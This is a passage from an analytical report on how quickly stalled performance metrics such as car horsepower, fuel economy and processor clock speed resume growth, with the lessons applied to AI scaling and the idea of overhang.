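# Whether a neglected performance metric can resume quickly: historical cases and AI scaling

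## What it means for a metric to be neglected and to resume

A technology has many measures of performance, and engineers rarely improve all of them together. They may let one stagnate or decline for years because their money and attention are going to another. The question is how fast the neglected measure can improve once they return to it, and what determines the speed. The answer matters especially to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), since AI developers can improve a system in several ways and have moved their spending among them. Older technologies have a longer record than AI, and their histories differ a good deal.

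The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) reports that the average new US car or light truck made 137 horsepower in model year 1975 and only 102 in 1981, while average fuel economy rose by more than half. Power then rose almost every year, to 135 horsepower by 1990, 158 by 1995 and 258 in 2024. Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, grew exponentially for years and then stalled in the early to mid-2000s. The National Research Council, in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), attributed the stall mainly to the extra electrical power that higher frequencies demand. Unlike horsepower, clock speed had still not resumed its rise by March 2025, according to Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025).

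Engineers in both industries had turned to other goals. Car makers could return to increasing power when buyers wanted it, but chip designers who tried to increase clock speed again would have faced the same heat problem that had made them stop.

### Effort, capacity and constraint

Horsepower and clock speed are *headline metrics*, the single numbers by which outsiders judge a technology's progress. Such a number can be a poor guide to what users get. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, distinguishes "features" from "performance proxies". A feature is good to have but falls well short of the purpose of the work, like the size of a ship. A performance proxy is close to that purpose, like the weight of cotton one person can gin in a day. Clock speed is a feature in this sense. A technology can keep improving after its headline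 metric stalls. Computers, for example, went on getting faster at standard test programs after clock rates stopped rising, as Shape of Code points out.

*Redirected effort* is engineering work and money that people move from improving one metric to improving another. It can still raise the level that the neglected metric could reach, because metrics share inputs. An engine designer who learns to get more work out of a litre of fuel can use the gain for economy this year and for acceleration ten years later. While the gain goes to economy, the engine's power stays flat, but the power the designer could offer rises. That unused improvement is *latent capacity*, which is what existing knowledge and inputs would already allow in a neglected metric if effort returned to it. It is hard to observe directly because nobody builds the products that would reveal it.

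A *binding constraint* is the limit that stops a metric from rising even when other inputs improve. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, found that the basic switching circuits of chips kept getting faster after 2000 while clock frequencies stagnated. Designers could have used this apparent latent capacity to raise clock speeds, but the resulting chips would have used energy inefficiently, so they used the faster circuits to do more work in each cycle instead. A constraint does not have to come from physics. The National Research Council gives the example of the mobile phone, which is limited to a few watts in total because people do not want to hold a hot one. Cost, law and weak demand can be just as binding.

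Evidence that the inputs improved during a stall establishes latent capacity only if no other limit would stop the metric as soon as engineers tried to raise it.

### Three kinds of stall

The reason a metric stopped growing is the best clue to how it might restart. Jeffrey Heninger collected possible causes in AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), including physical limits, basic designs that engineers have already perfected, changes in relative costs, regulation, and wartime shifts in research. For this report, the causes fall into three groups: deliberate choices, limits within the technology, and outside forces.

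A stall by choice happens when people could improve the metric but have better uses for their effort. In Heninger's example, tractor manufacturers have less reason to improve fuel efficiency if fuel gets cheaper. Recovery from this kind of stall should be fairly fast if work on related goals has built up latent capacity in the meantime. Even then, the pace depends on how often manufacturers replace their designs. The EPA puts a vehicle's redesign cycle at roughly five years, so a car industry with plenty of unused engine technology would still need several years to bring it into the average new vehicle.

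When the limit lies inside the technology, more effort on the existing design helps little. The metric will probably stall for a long time, then grow rapidly if somebody finds a way round the limit. For example, progress in optical fibre, usually measured as the data rate multiplied by the distance the signal can travel, stopped for about five years from 1985. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger explains that most new generations of cable had needed one significant change, but the generation after the stall needed three at the same time. Once engineers had all three, the metric caught up with its old trend. But engineers may never find a way round a limit, and the length of the wait doesn't show whether they will.

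War or law can also stop work on a metric that engineers were able and willing to improve. Recovery then depends on whether the inputs kept improving during the halt and whether the restriction really ended. Recovery may come long after the restriction ends, as it did for the world land speed record. Record-breaking stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry to other work. Engine development continued and produced the jet engine, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Apart from a new record in 1947, significant progress did not resume until 1963, eighteen years after the war, and then it was extremely fast for two years.

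Real cases mix these causes. EPA attributes the lighter cars of the late 1970s to fuel economy standards and higher gasoline prices, which together put car makers under heavy pressure. But the standards did not cap horsepower, so a manufacturer that could meet the fuel economy target and add power was free to do both. The car case therefore belongs with stalls by choice.

### Four outcomes, with numbers

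*Resumption* means the return of growth after a stall, at whatever speed, so the word covers some very different futures. Suppose a metric stands at 100 after growing 10% a year, and then does not move for ten years. Had growth continued, it would have reached 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259. If the metric starts growing again when effort returns, that counts as resumption, whether or not it ever catches up with its old trend.

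The metric might jump from 100 straight back to the old trendline at 259. It might grow faster than before and close part of the gap. It might grow at its old 10% from the lower level, reaching 110 a year later. Or it might stay at 100. The table shows each case over another ten years, with the partial recovery assumed to be five years of growth at 20% and then a return to 10%.

| Outcome | Year 10 (effort returns) | Year 11 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
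|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate return to the old trendline | 259 | 285 | 418 | 673 |
| Faster growth that closes part of the gap | 100 | 120 | 249 | 401 |
| Old growth rate from the lower level | 100 | 110 | 161 | 259 |
| No resumption | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A metric that returns to its old growth rate can look recovered while it is still behind its old trend. The metric reaches 259 in year 20, ten years late, and it will stay ten years late for as long as both lines grow at 10%. The absolute shortfall widens from 159 units in year 10 to 414 in year 20.

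*Catch-up growth* is growth faster than the old trend that closes some or all of the gap. It takes longer than one might guess because the old trendline keeps rising. At 20% a year, twice the old rate, the metric needs about eleven years to reach the trendline. At 50% a year, it needs about three. In the table's partial recovery case, five years of doubled growth cut the delay from ten years to about five and a half.

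Each outcome has historical examples. Optical fibre comes closest to a full return to trend. The land speed record regained most of the lost ground after 1963 but did not quite return to its old trend. Many other series that AI Impacts examined continued at a similar or slower rate after a pause, and clock speed did not resume at all. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simple models for AI. In one, developers catch up to an underlying curve as soon as they are free to. In the other, a pause delays all later progress by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where.

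All of this assumes that the old trendline is the right standard, but a metric that grew 10% a year before a stall might have slowed down anyway.

### A yardstick for "quickly"

AI Impacts compares gains in different units, such as horsepower and megahertz, by converting each gain into the number of years the previous trend would have needed to produce it. In an invented example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new design now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five years, so the metric is 95 years ahead of schedule.

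A *discontinuity* is a single advance worth many years of earlier progress. AI Impacts sets the threshold at ten years and calls a discontinuity large if it is worth at least one hundred. Its researchers called a discontinuity "robust" only if they judged the earlier trend regular enough for the new point to be a clear break from it.

Because AI Impacts subtracts elapsed time when it measures a discontinuity, a stalled metric can return to its old trend in one jump without registering any discontinuity. The jump from 100 to 259 after ten flat years equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the ten years that passed leaves zero. AI Impacts acknowledges that even a century of missing progress arriving all at once would not count. This makes sense for finding out whether a technology ever ran ahead of its long-run trend. But a metric that multiplies by 2.6 overnight is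 still abrupt for people who must adapt to the change, and a survey that counts only discontinuities may miss it.

The result also depends on which trend the analyst extends. If the same metric has a data point for every year and the analyst fits the trend to the last twenty years, ten of growth and ten flat, average growth is only 4.9% a year. The jump to 259 then equals twenty years of progress, and because the last data point is one year old, it counts as a discontinuity of nineteen years. Since the choice of trend can change the result when the technology is the same, it is safer to give two figures for a stalled metric, the growth rate after the stall compared with the rate before it, and the number of years by which the metric is still behind its pre-stall trend.

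The type of metric also seems to matter. Among the trends that AI Impacts studied, 13 of 16 product features had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, compared with 2 of 6 performance proxies for products. Large discontinuities occurred in 11 of the 16 features and none of the six proxies. The numbers are small, and the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the difference between features and proxies deserves more weight than the exact percentages. One plausible reason for the difference is that a builder can improve a single feature greatly by sacrificing others, while a proxy closer to the product's purpose also reflects those sacrifices. Headline metrics are often single features, so a jump in one may overstate what users gained.

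### The same question in AI

AI developers can increase several inputs to their systems, such as model size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation they use. Each of these is a *scaling dimension*. "Compute" is short for computing resources, and *training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to make a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a sequence of stages. In the first, *pre-training*, a model learns general patterns from an enormous collection of text, images or other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in *post-training*. One method is *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check automatically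 whether an output is correct. *Inference compute* is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers, including any intermediate reasoning it writes out first. Developers can increase inference compute immediately for a hard question, whereas more pre-training requires another long run. There is therefore no reason to expect these dimensions to resume at the same speed.

Earlier gains in AI came largely from pre-training bigger models with more data and compute. Bengio and colleagues write that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. Developers kept training larger models, so any neglect of pre-training has been relative. It has accounted for a smaller share of the progress and perhaps received a smaller share of the attention.

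In debates about AI, latent capacity is usually called *overhang*, the gap between what developers could quickly build with the inputs they have and what they have built. Writers use the word in several senses. For Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, an overhang exists to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, and one could measure it by how many times larger their training runs could become. An overhang can persist for years without any jump in capabilities if a laboratory has the chips for a much larger run but sees no profit in it or faces a legal limit that nobody lifts.

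## Latent capacity: car power and fuel economy

Unused capacity is hard to observe, but cars offer a way to estimate it. In any one year manufacturers sell hundreds of models, ranging from light, fuel-efficient cars to heavy, fast ones. The differences among them show roughly how much fuel economy a manufacturer gives up for extra power. Repeating the comparison for later years shows whether the available combinations of power and fuel economy are improving, even if average fuel economy stays the same.

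The *trade-off frontier* is the set of best combinations of power and fuel economy that manufacturers can build with a given year's technology. A manufacturer can move along the frontier, for instance by fitting a smaller engine that saves fuel but has less power. Engineers can also push the frontier outward, so that a new car gets more power from the same fuel. Moving along the frontier can be quick because the technology already exists, whereas pushing it outward requires new engineering.

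### How much fuel economy was available

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated the frontier from about 27,000 entries covering nearly all the cars and light trucks on sale in the United States between 1980 and 2006. Light trucks are pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles. The simpler of the two main equations is:

ln mpgᵢₜ = Tₜ + β₁ ln wᵢₜ + β₂ ln hpᵢₜ + β₃ ln tqᵢₜ + Xᵢₜ′B + εᵢₜ

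Here mpg is the miles per gallon of vehicle i in year t, w is its weight, hp is its horsepower, and tq is its torque, the turning force of the engine. X stands for other features, such as a diesel engine or a manual gearbox, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, each β is roughly the percentage change in fuel economy associated with a 1% change in the corresponding attribute. For cars, 10% less weight is associated with about 4.2% better fuel economy, and 10% less horsepower with about 2.6%. The estimated effect of torque is small and imprecise for cars, but for light trucks torque matters more than horsepower.

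The term Tₜ, which has a separate value for each year, measures how much further a vehicle of given weight and power could go on a gallon than in 1980. Knittel estimates that if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels, fuel economy could have risen by 58% for cars and 59% for light trucks by 2006. These percentages are cautious, since the six main estimates for cars convert to between 62% and 69%. The actual fuel economy of the new fleet rose only 15%.

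The coefficients also show what used up the rest of the frontier's movement. The average car on offer had 111 horsepower in 1980 and 247 in 2006, and its weight rose 14%. The extra horsepower accounts for about two-fifths of the total movement, and weight and torque account for another seventh.

Another of Knittel's calculations measures latent capacity more directly. In 2006 the new fleet averaged 25.8 mpg on the government's laboratory test. With 2006 technology and the same mix of cars and trucks, a return to 1980 weight and power would have raised the average to 33.1 mpg, a gain of 28%. If buyers had also gone back to four cars for every light truck, as in 1980, the average would have reached 36.6 mpg, a gain of 42%.

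These figures may overstate progress because Knittel had no data on costs, which a frontier should hold constant. If manufacturers spent more on each car over time, some of the apparent progress came from that extra spending. Adding vehicle prices to the equation lowered the estimate for cars only slightly, from 0.511 to 0.483 in logarithms, which suggests that this bias is small.

Disagreement between studies is more of a concern. MacKenzie and Heywood (2015), in *Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009*, note that past estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely. Knittel discusses one by Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling, who calculated that fuel economy would have been 12% higher from 1987 to 2004 had weight, size and acceleration stayed constant. Knittel's method gives about 22%, and he suspects that their rough proxies for engine efficiency lowered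 their figure. Even 12% is a large unrealized gain in fuel economy for a period in which the average new vehicle fell from 22.0 mpg to 19.3, by EPA's count.

### Horsepower came back gradually

Average horsepower fell in the late 1970s even though engines were improving. EPA's averages imply that gasoline engines produced 0.47 horsepower per cubic inch of cylinder volume in 1975 and 0.54 in 1980. Cars lost power because manufacturers fitted engines that were a third smaller. An engine of average 1975 size with the 1980 output per cubic inch would have made about 157 horsepower, compared with 105 for the average 1980 gasoline engine. This estimate is rough because big engines tend to produce less power per cubic inch than small ones, but manufacturers could clearly have offered much more power than they did.

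Carmakers took about fifteen years to offer that much power. The average new vehicle reached 158 horsepower in 1995. The table gives average yearly rates of change, calculated from EPA's figures for new vehicles. The 0-to-60 time is the number of seconds a vehicle needs to reach 60 miles per hour from a standstill, so a decrease is an improvement.

| Model years | Horsepower | 0-to-60 time | Weight | Fuel economy |
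|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | −5.4% | no data | −4.5% | +7.9% |
| 1980–1990 | +2.6% | −3.0% | +0.6% | +1.0% |
| 1990–2005 | +3.0% | −1.6% | +1.1% | −0.4% |
| 2005–2015 | +0.9% | −0.8% | −0.1% | +2.1% |
| 2015–2024 | +1.3% | −1.1% | +0.8% | +1.1% |

Horsepower doubled from 104 in 1980 to 209 in 2005. Growth was steady but never very fast, reaching only 3.4% a year in the best five-year period, 1985 to 1990. Determining whether this was catch-up growth would require a trend from before the decline, but EPA's data begin in 1975.

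The 0-to-60 time clearly fell, from 15.6 seconds in 1980 to 11.5 in 1990 and 7.5 in 2024. The exact values are less reliable than the horsepower figures, because EPA calculates most of them from other vehicle attributes and the method has changed. For example, an older US Department of Energy table gives 9.9 seconds for 2005, while EPA now gives 9.0.

The largest one-year rise in average horsepower since 2003 came in 2011, from 214 to 230. That was equal to roughly three years of progress at the 1990 to 2005 pace of about five horsepower a year, far short of a discontinuity, and half of the gain disappeared the following year. For the 1980s and 1990s, EPA prints figures only for every fifth year, but the average never rose by more than 23 horsepower between them, and EPA describes growth in almost every year.

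Manufacturers could have restored power much faster by going back to large engines, but they would have had to give up fuel economy. The federal Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards limited how far they could do that by requiring passenger cars to average 27.5 mpg on the laboratory test by 1985, up from 18 in 1978. So most of the new power probably had to come from continued technical progress. According to EPA, output per cubic inch of engine displacement has risen steadily by about 0.02 horsepower a year for fifty years, both when average horsepower was falling and when it was rising.

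### Fuel economy's two recoveries

Fuel economy has stagnated twice in the past century. Sivak and Tsimhoni (2009) found in *Fuel efficiency of vehicles on U.S. roads* that vehicles in use averaged 14 mpg in 1923 and only 11.9 in 1973. After the 1973 oil embargo, the average rose 42%, to 16.9 mpg by 1991. New vehicles improved much faster, from 13.1 mpg in 1975 to 22.0 in 1987, but drivers keep cars for years, so the average for all vehicles in use rose more slowly.

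The only real jump in the new-vehicle series came in model year 1980, when the average rose 21%, from 15.9 to 19.2 mpg. That equaled almost five years of progress at the pace of the preceding four years. The jump was too small to count as a discontinuity against that trend, though it would look very large against the flat half-century before 1973. In the same year, manufacturers abruptly replaced many 8-cylinder engines with 4- and 6-cylinder ones, moving along the frontier with engines they already knew how to make. Klier and Linn (2014), in *The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption*, cite their own earlier finding that lower weight and horsepower explain about half of the rise in fuel economy in the early 1980s.

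Average fuel economy then went through a long second stall. It was 21.3 mpg in 1985 and 19.9 in 2005, before recovering to 24.6 in 2015 and 27.2 in 2024. The total gain from the 2004 low was 41%, or 1.7% a year, compared with 4.4% a year between 1975 and 1987.

The two biggest yearly gains in this later recovery came in 2009, when the average rose from 21.0 to 22.4 mpg, and in 2012, when it rose from 22.3 to 23.6. As in 1980, the average new vehicle became lighter and less powerful in both years. The Department of Energy's table shows a loss of 171 pounds and 11 horsepower in 2009, a recession year in which production fell to its lowest level since at least 1975. Both times, horsepower returned to its previous level within two years.

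By a rough comparison with Knittel's projections for 2020, new technical progress alone was enough to account for the recovery, without the latent capacity he measured. He projected that the fleet average would rise 29% if technology kept improving at its average rate, and weight, power and the mix of vehicles stayed as they were in 2006. If vehicles also returned to 1980 weight and power, it would rise 66%. EPA's average rose 26% between 2006 and 2020, from 20.1 to 25.4 mpg. EPA and Knittel use different sets of tests, so only the percentages are comparable, but the actual rise is close to the projection in which vehicles did not become lighter or less powerful.

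### Why the stored capacity stayed where it was

Using this latent capacity would have required buyers to accept less of something else. Fuel economy improved from 2004 to 2024, but average horsepower also rose by another 23% and weight by 6%.

The trade-off between power and fuel economy also favors power. In Knittel's estimates for cars, a 1% outward move of the frontier allows either 1% better fuel economy or nearly 4% more horsepower, with weight and torque held constant. A manufacturer can therefore add a lot of power by forgoing a modest improvement in fuel economy. Sacrificing power yields much less, since halving both horsepower and torque would raise a car's fuel economy by only about 24%. The same engineering progress can therefore look faster when measured by power than by fuel economy.

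A manufacturer has to wait for the next redesign even to put existing technology to a new use. Klier and Linn report that manufacturers redesign vehicle models every four to six years and engines every seven to ten. Between redesigns they can add a gear to the transmission or retune the engine, but not make large changes. If a company on a five-year cycle redesigned a fifth of its models each year, a technology ready today would be in only three-fifths of its new vehicles after three years.

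Adoption takes longer across the whole industry because companies start at different times. EPA followed seven technologies in passenger cars and found that they took about 15 to 20 years on average to reach their greatest share of production, though individual manufacturers were often much quicker. Direct injection, which sprays fuel straight into the cylinder for better control of combustion, first appeared in EPA's data in 2007 and was in almost 80% of new vehicles by 2024. *The Effects of Market Size and Fuel Costs on Fuel-Saving Technology Adoption* (Klier, Linn and Zhou, 2016) also found a strong link between a vehicle's sales and how much fuel-saving technology its maker puts into it.

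Car technologies can spread faster under strong pressure. The share of new vehicles with carburettors, mechanical devices that mix fuel with air, fell from 56% in 1985 to 2% in 1990. The EPA names stricter emissions standards as an important reason. Front-wheel drive, which saves fuel, went from 5% of new vehicles in 1975 to 64% in 1990. Don MacKenzie, Heywood's co-author, says in *Fuel economy improvements in US climate commitment on par with 1970s gains* (2015) that these changes look like low-hanging fruit in retrospect, "but that doesn't mean they were easy."

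### What fuel standards changed

Regulation could speed up progress at the frontier by making manufacturers adopt technology faster. It could also change the direction of progress by making them use more of the gains for fuel economy and less for power. Knittel found signs that regulation sped up progress. In the years when the car standards were tightening, up to 1985, the frontier for cars moved out by about 3.5% a year, compared with an average of 1.87% for the whole period. But gasoline was also expensive then, and in Knittel's data progress correlates slightly more strongly with gasoline prices than with changes in the standards.

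Klier and Linn tried to separate the effects of regulation from those of fuel prices. They studied the US standards for light trucks adopted in 2003, the US standards for cars and light trucks adopted in 2007, and European limits on carbon dioxide emissions from the same year. They estimated a frontier for each model and year, allowing it to move further when the manufacturer had redesigned the engine. Then they compared companies, which face the same gasoline prices but come under more pressure from a new standard the further their vehicles are from meeting it. If the standard matters, the companies under more pressure should change more.

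On simple averages, the frontier for US cars shifted outward twice as fast after 2007 as it had from 2000 to 2007. Until 2007, most of the gains went to horsepower and other attributes, and fuel consumption stayed flat. Afterwards, fuel consumption fell about as fast as the frontier moved.

The comparison between companies supports a causal effect most clearly for light trucks. In 2007 to 2009, a manufacturer under pressure one standard deviation above the mean adopted technology at a rate of about 3% a year, twice the average of 1.5%. It also gave up torque to cut fuel consumption by a further 5%, compared with a manufacturer under average pressure. For US cars, Klier and Linn found a smaller effect on the rate in 2010 to 2012 and no clear effect on the direction. European standards had small effects on both.

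Two doubts remain about the US results. Fuel prices and the recession could have had the largest effect on the companies under the most pressure from the standards, though Klier and Linn ran several checks and found little sign of this. They also had too few years of data to distinguish a lasting increase in the rate of technology adoption from a one-time increase. If the increase was one-time, the standards mostly brought forward technology that companies would have adopted a little later.

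Klier and Linn estimate that when manufacturers redirected effort toward fuel economy, buyers of US light trucks lost power that was worth about as much to them as the fuel they saved. This helps to explain why manufacturers had not made the shift without pressure. EPA removed some of that pressure in February 2026 when it eliminated its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, although the separate fuel economy standards remain.

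### Single cars can jump when the fleet cannot

A fleet average changes slowly because it combines hundreds of models, most of which are the same as last year. Individual models can do far better than the average. In 1990, when the average new vehicle got 21.2 mpg, General Motors sold a small car, the Metro, that got 53.4. In the later years for which EPA lists a most efficient model, no gasoline car without a hybrid system has matched that figure. This is partly because EPA's older figures are somewhat generous by current methods, especially for very economical cars, but probably mainly because very light cars have almost vanished from the market.

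Electric cars broke this pattern. The EPA rates them in miles per gallon of gasoline equivalent, counting the electricity they use as gasoline with the same energy content. The most economical vehicle on sale got 28.3 mpg in 1975 and 60.2 in 2010, a gain of about 0.9 a year. In 2015 the most economical was the battery-powered BMW i3, at 121.3. That gain would have taken 67 years at the earlier pace, so by AI Impacts' method the best single model was about 62 years ahead of the earlier trend. The fleet average rose from 22.6 to 24.6 mpg over the same five years.

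Acceleration can jump for a similar reason. A gasoline engine delivers its full power only at high rotation speed, but an electric motor can generally deliver its maximum torque from a standstill. A manufacturer that replaces the engine with a motor therefore skips the gradual improvements to engines and transmissions that lowered the average 0-to-60 time over four decades. The average Tesla of model year 2024 reached 60 miles per hour in 5.6 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for the average new vehicle, and weighed only about 1% more. At the rate of improvement since 2005, the average vehicle would need around 30 years to close that gap.

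Part of the difference comes from the kind of car Tesla sells. Mercedes vehicles averaged 5.7 seconds that year and BMWs 5.9, and most of those had combustion engines. Electric motors make it easier to build quick cars without the usual loss of fuel economy. EPA finds that combustion and hybrid vehicles with more horsepower tend to have lower fuel economy, but it finds no clear relationship among battery-electric cars.

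The effect of battery-electric cars on the fleet depends on how many people buy them. They made up 7.2% of new vehicles in 2024. If they are about two seconds quicker than the rest, they lower the average 0-to-60 time by only about 0.14 seconds. Their share was 9.8% in 2023, and when it fell, average horsepower dropped from 268 to 258 and the average 0-to-60 time rose from 7.3 to 7.5 seconds. Average fuel economy also depends on their sales. Without battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, the 2024 average would have been 25.6 mpg, only 1 mpg better than in 2015.

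## Binding physical limits: processor clock speed

Car makers could gain a lot of engine power by giving up a little fuel economy, but chip designers face a much worse tradeoff when they raise clock speed. A 1% increase can require about 3% more electrical power, nearly all of which becomes heat that a cooling system has to remove. Transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, got faster, but this heat kept designers from using that speed to raise clock speeds.

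### Why speed costs so much power

A transistor circuit uses energy each time it switches, because it has to charge or discharge a small capacitance, its ability to hold electric charge. A chip's switching power follows the relation

P ∝ C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance that the chip switches, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency.

Doubling the frequency alone would double the power. But a given transistor needs more voltage to switch faster, so once a chip runs as fast as its present voltage allows, a designer must raise both. If voltage has to double along with frequency, power rises eightfold (2² × 2), and a 100-watt chip would use 800 watts. Voltage and frequency don't rise in exact proportion in real chips, so this cubic relationship is only a rule of thumb.

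By the same arithmetic, slower processors can do more work per unit of power. If a designer lowers both frequency and voltage by 20%, power falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its old level. Two processors at the lower speed then use about as much power as one at the higher speed, and they can do up to 1.6 times as much work if the software can divide it evenly between them. When a chip has several processors, engineers call each one a *core*.

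### Dennard scaling and the end of falling voltage

For decades, chip makers avoided most of the extra heat from faster clock speeds because smaller transistors could run on less voltage. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues published the rule that if a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same proportion, each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before, although it holds more transistors and they switch faster.

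Shekhar Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, calculated the effects of the usual step from one generation of chips to the next, a 30% reduction in size. Borkar ran circuit research at Intel, then the largest chip maker. The table follows that calculation and gives each quantity as a multiple of its value before the reduction.

| Quantity | Voltage also falls 30% | Voltage stays the same |
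|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 2.04 |

If voltage can't fall, heat per unit of area doubles in a single generation. Even if the designer gives up the increase in frequency, it would still rise by 43%, and keeping it level would require cutting the clock speed by 30%. These figures assume that every transistor is as busy as before, and designers can avoid some of the heat by leaving parts of the chip idle. Still, shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage doesn't automatically create spare clock speed that designers can use later.

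Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold. When designers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But no transistor turns off completely, and in the technology Borkar described, each 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold increased leakage current tenfold in a hot chip. Borkar projected that leakage power would grow about fivefold with each generation while switching power stayed constant. At that rate, even a small leak becomes a large share of total power within a few generations.

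Voltage was hard to reduce below about 1 volt, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*. The insulating layer inside each transistor also leaked heavily once it was less than about seven atoms thick. Manufacturers addressed the leakage in 2007 by switching to materials such as hafnium oxide, and transistors kept shrinking. Clock speed did not recover, because the voltage problem remained.

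### The reserves behind the earlier growth

A 30% reduction in size should make a clock about 43% faster. Borkar found that Intel's clocks had instead doubled in speed with each generation, mostly because designers were also changing how processors worked. They divided the handling of each instruction into a *pipeline*, a series of stages like an assembly line. When each stage does less, the clock can tick faster. Danowitz and colleagues note that Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 had two stages, while a later version of the Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, had more than thirty. They calculate that processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 MHz if clocks had only kept pace with the speed of the basic circuits.

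The industry also had room to lower voltage. Manufacturers had kept chips at 5 volts by convention for years because heat was not yet a concern. According to figures Intel supplied for AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, the first Pentium of 1993 ran at 66 MHz on 5 volts, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 ran at 1.5 GHz on 1.7 volts. Clock speed rose 23-fold in those seven years, while the lower voltage alone cut the energy needed to switch a given capacitance almost ninefold. Another reduction of that size would have required lowering the voltage to about 0.6 volts, well below the practical minimum.

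Heat still rose, with power per unit of area increasing more than 32-fold between the 80386 and 2005 in the CPU DB data. Danowitz and colleagues point out that it should have risen even more. From the 80386 to the Pentium 4, transistor features shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and frequency rose 200-fold, which implies a 200-fold increase in power per unit of area (16 × 200 / 4²). Engineers avoided much of this increase with techniques such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal in idle parts of the chip. The savings grew for years but had levelled off at about eightfold by the time of the study.

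The growth in clock speed had therefore depended partly on gains that nobody could repeat indefinitely. Growth would probably have slowed even if designers had kept clock speed as their main goal, so the old trendline is a demanding standard for judging later growth.

### From 10 GHz to several cores

Engineers at Intel foresaw the problem. Borkar noted in 1999 that processors already used more power per unit of area than the heating coil of a kitchen hot plate. If trends continued, the successor to a 100-watt processor from 1999 would use about 2,000 watts in 2010.

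The company went on forecasting much faster clocks. In December 2000 it said that it would build 10 GHz processors in the next five to ten years (Bekker, 2000, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*). The following June, Intel (2001) raised the forecast to almost 20 GHz by about 2007. Both forecasts assumed that the chips would run on less than one volt, so they depended on the voltage reduction that proved difficult.

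In the Intel paper *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Pat Gelsinger (2001) predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz by 2010, but also wrote that power consumption ruled out "business as usual" and suggested putting several processors on one chip. He based this suggestion on Fred Pollack's observation that a new processor design with twice the area delivers only about 1.4 times the performance. Two separate processors in the same area can deliver nearly twice the performance on work that divides well between them.

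Prescott brought the problem into Intel's main product line. It used more power than the chip it replaced, even though its transistors were smaller. In May 2004 Intel cancelled Prescott's successor, Tejas, which it had planned to release in the second quarter of 2005. It moved the project's resources to dual-core processors and brought those processors forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. Intel already had a better starting point in its laptop chips. The Register's *Intel to 'ditch' Pentium 4 core after Prescott* describes a new laptop chip, Dothan, which performed about as well as a Pentium 4 at a much lower clock speed.

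On 14 October 2004 Intel also cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4, which it had already postponed once. A spokesman called this "a symbolically tough decision because of the magic 'four' number" (Hachman 2004, *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4*). Intel's fastest chip stayed at 3.8 GHz. Intel's first PC processor had run at 5 MHz in 1979, so clock speed had grown about 760-fold in 25 years, or 30% a year.

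### How much of the stall was neglect

An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that the company ended Tejas because dual-core chips made more business sense, not because of engineering difficulties. After the October cancellation, The Register (2004) still expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006. According to CDRinfo, the analyst Dean McCarron thought Intel could probably have made a 4 GHz chip already. If they were right, clock speed in 2004 looks rather like horsepower in the late 1970s, a metric that engineers had stopped improving but could improve again.

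A 4 GHz chip would have been only 5% faster than the one Intel was selling, and no physical law prevented such a small increase. But each further increase was harder to achieve and brought less benefit. Gelsinger had pointed out that processor clocks became 50 times faster in a decade, while the connections to the rest of the computer became less than ten times faster. Fetching data from main memory had once taken as long as executing a few instructions, but now it took as long as executing hundreds. With a faster clock, the processor would spend even more cycles waiting.

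The way designers used their faster circuits also fits a heat limit better than neglect. Danowitz and colleagues found that designers put more work into each pipeline stage, because very short stages waste energy. The circuits that hold results between stages use power at every clock tick, and a long pipeline has more unfinished work to discard when the processor wrongly guesses which instruction comes next. Engineers moved their effort elsewhere because heat had made designs with fast clocks unattractive.

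That effort could do little for clock speed. Suppose engineers halve the capacitance that a processor has to switch. If voltage must rise in step with frequency, power is proportional to capacitance times the cube of frequency, so the clock can run only 26% faster at the same power. Alternatively, the designer can use the saving to run twice as many cores. Two decades of better energy efficiency could therefore greatly increase total computing power while leaving only modest untapped gains in clock speed.

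### Possible speeds and affordable speeds

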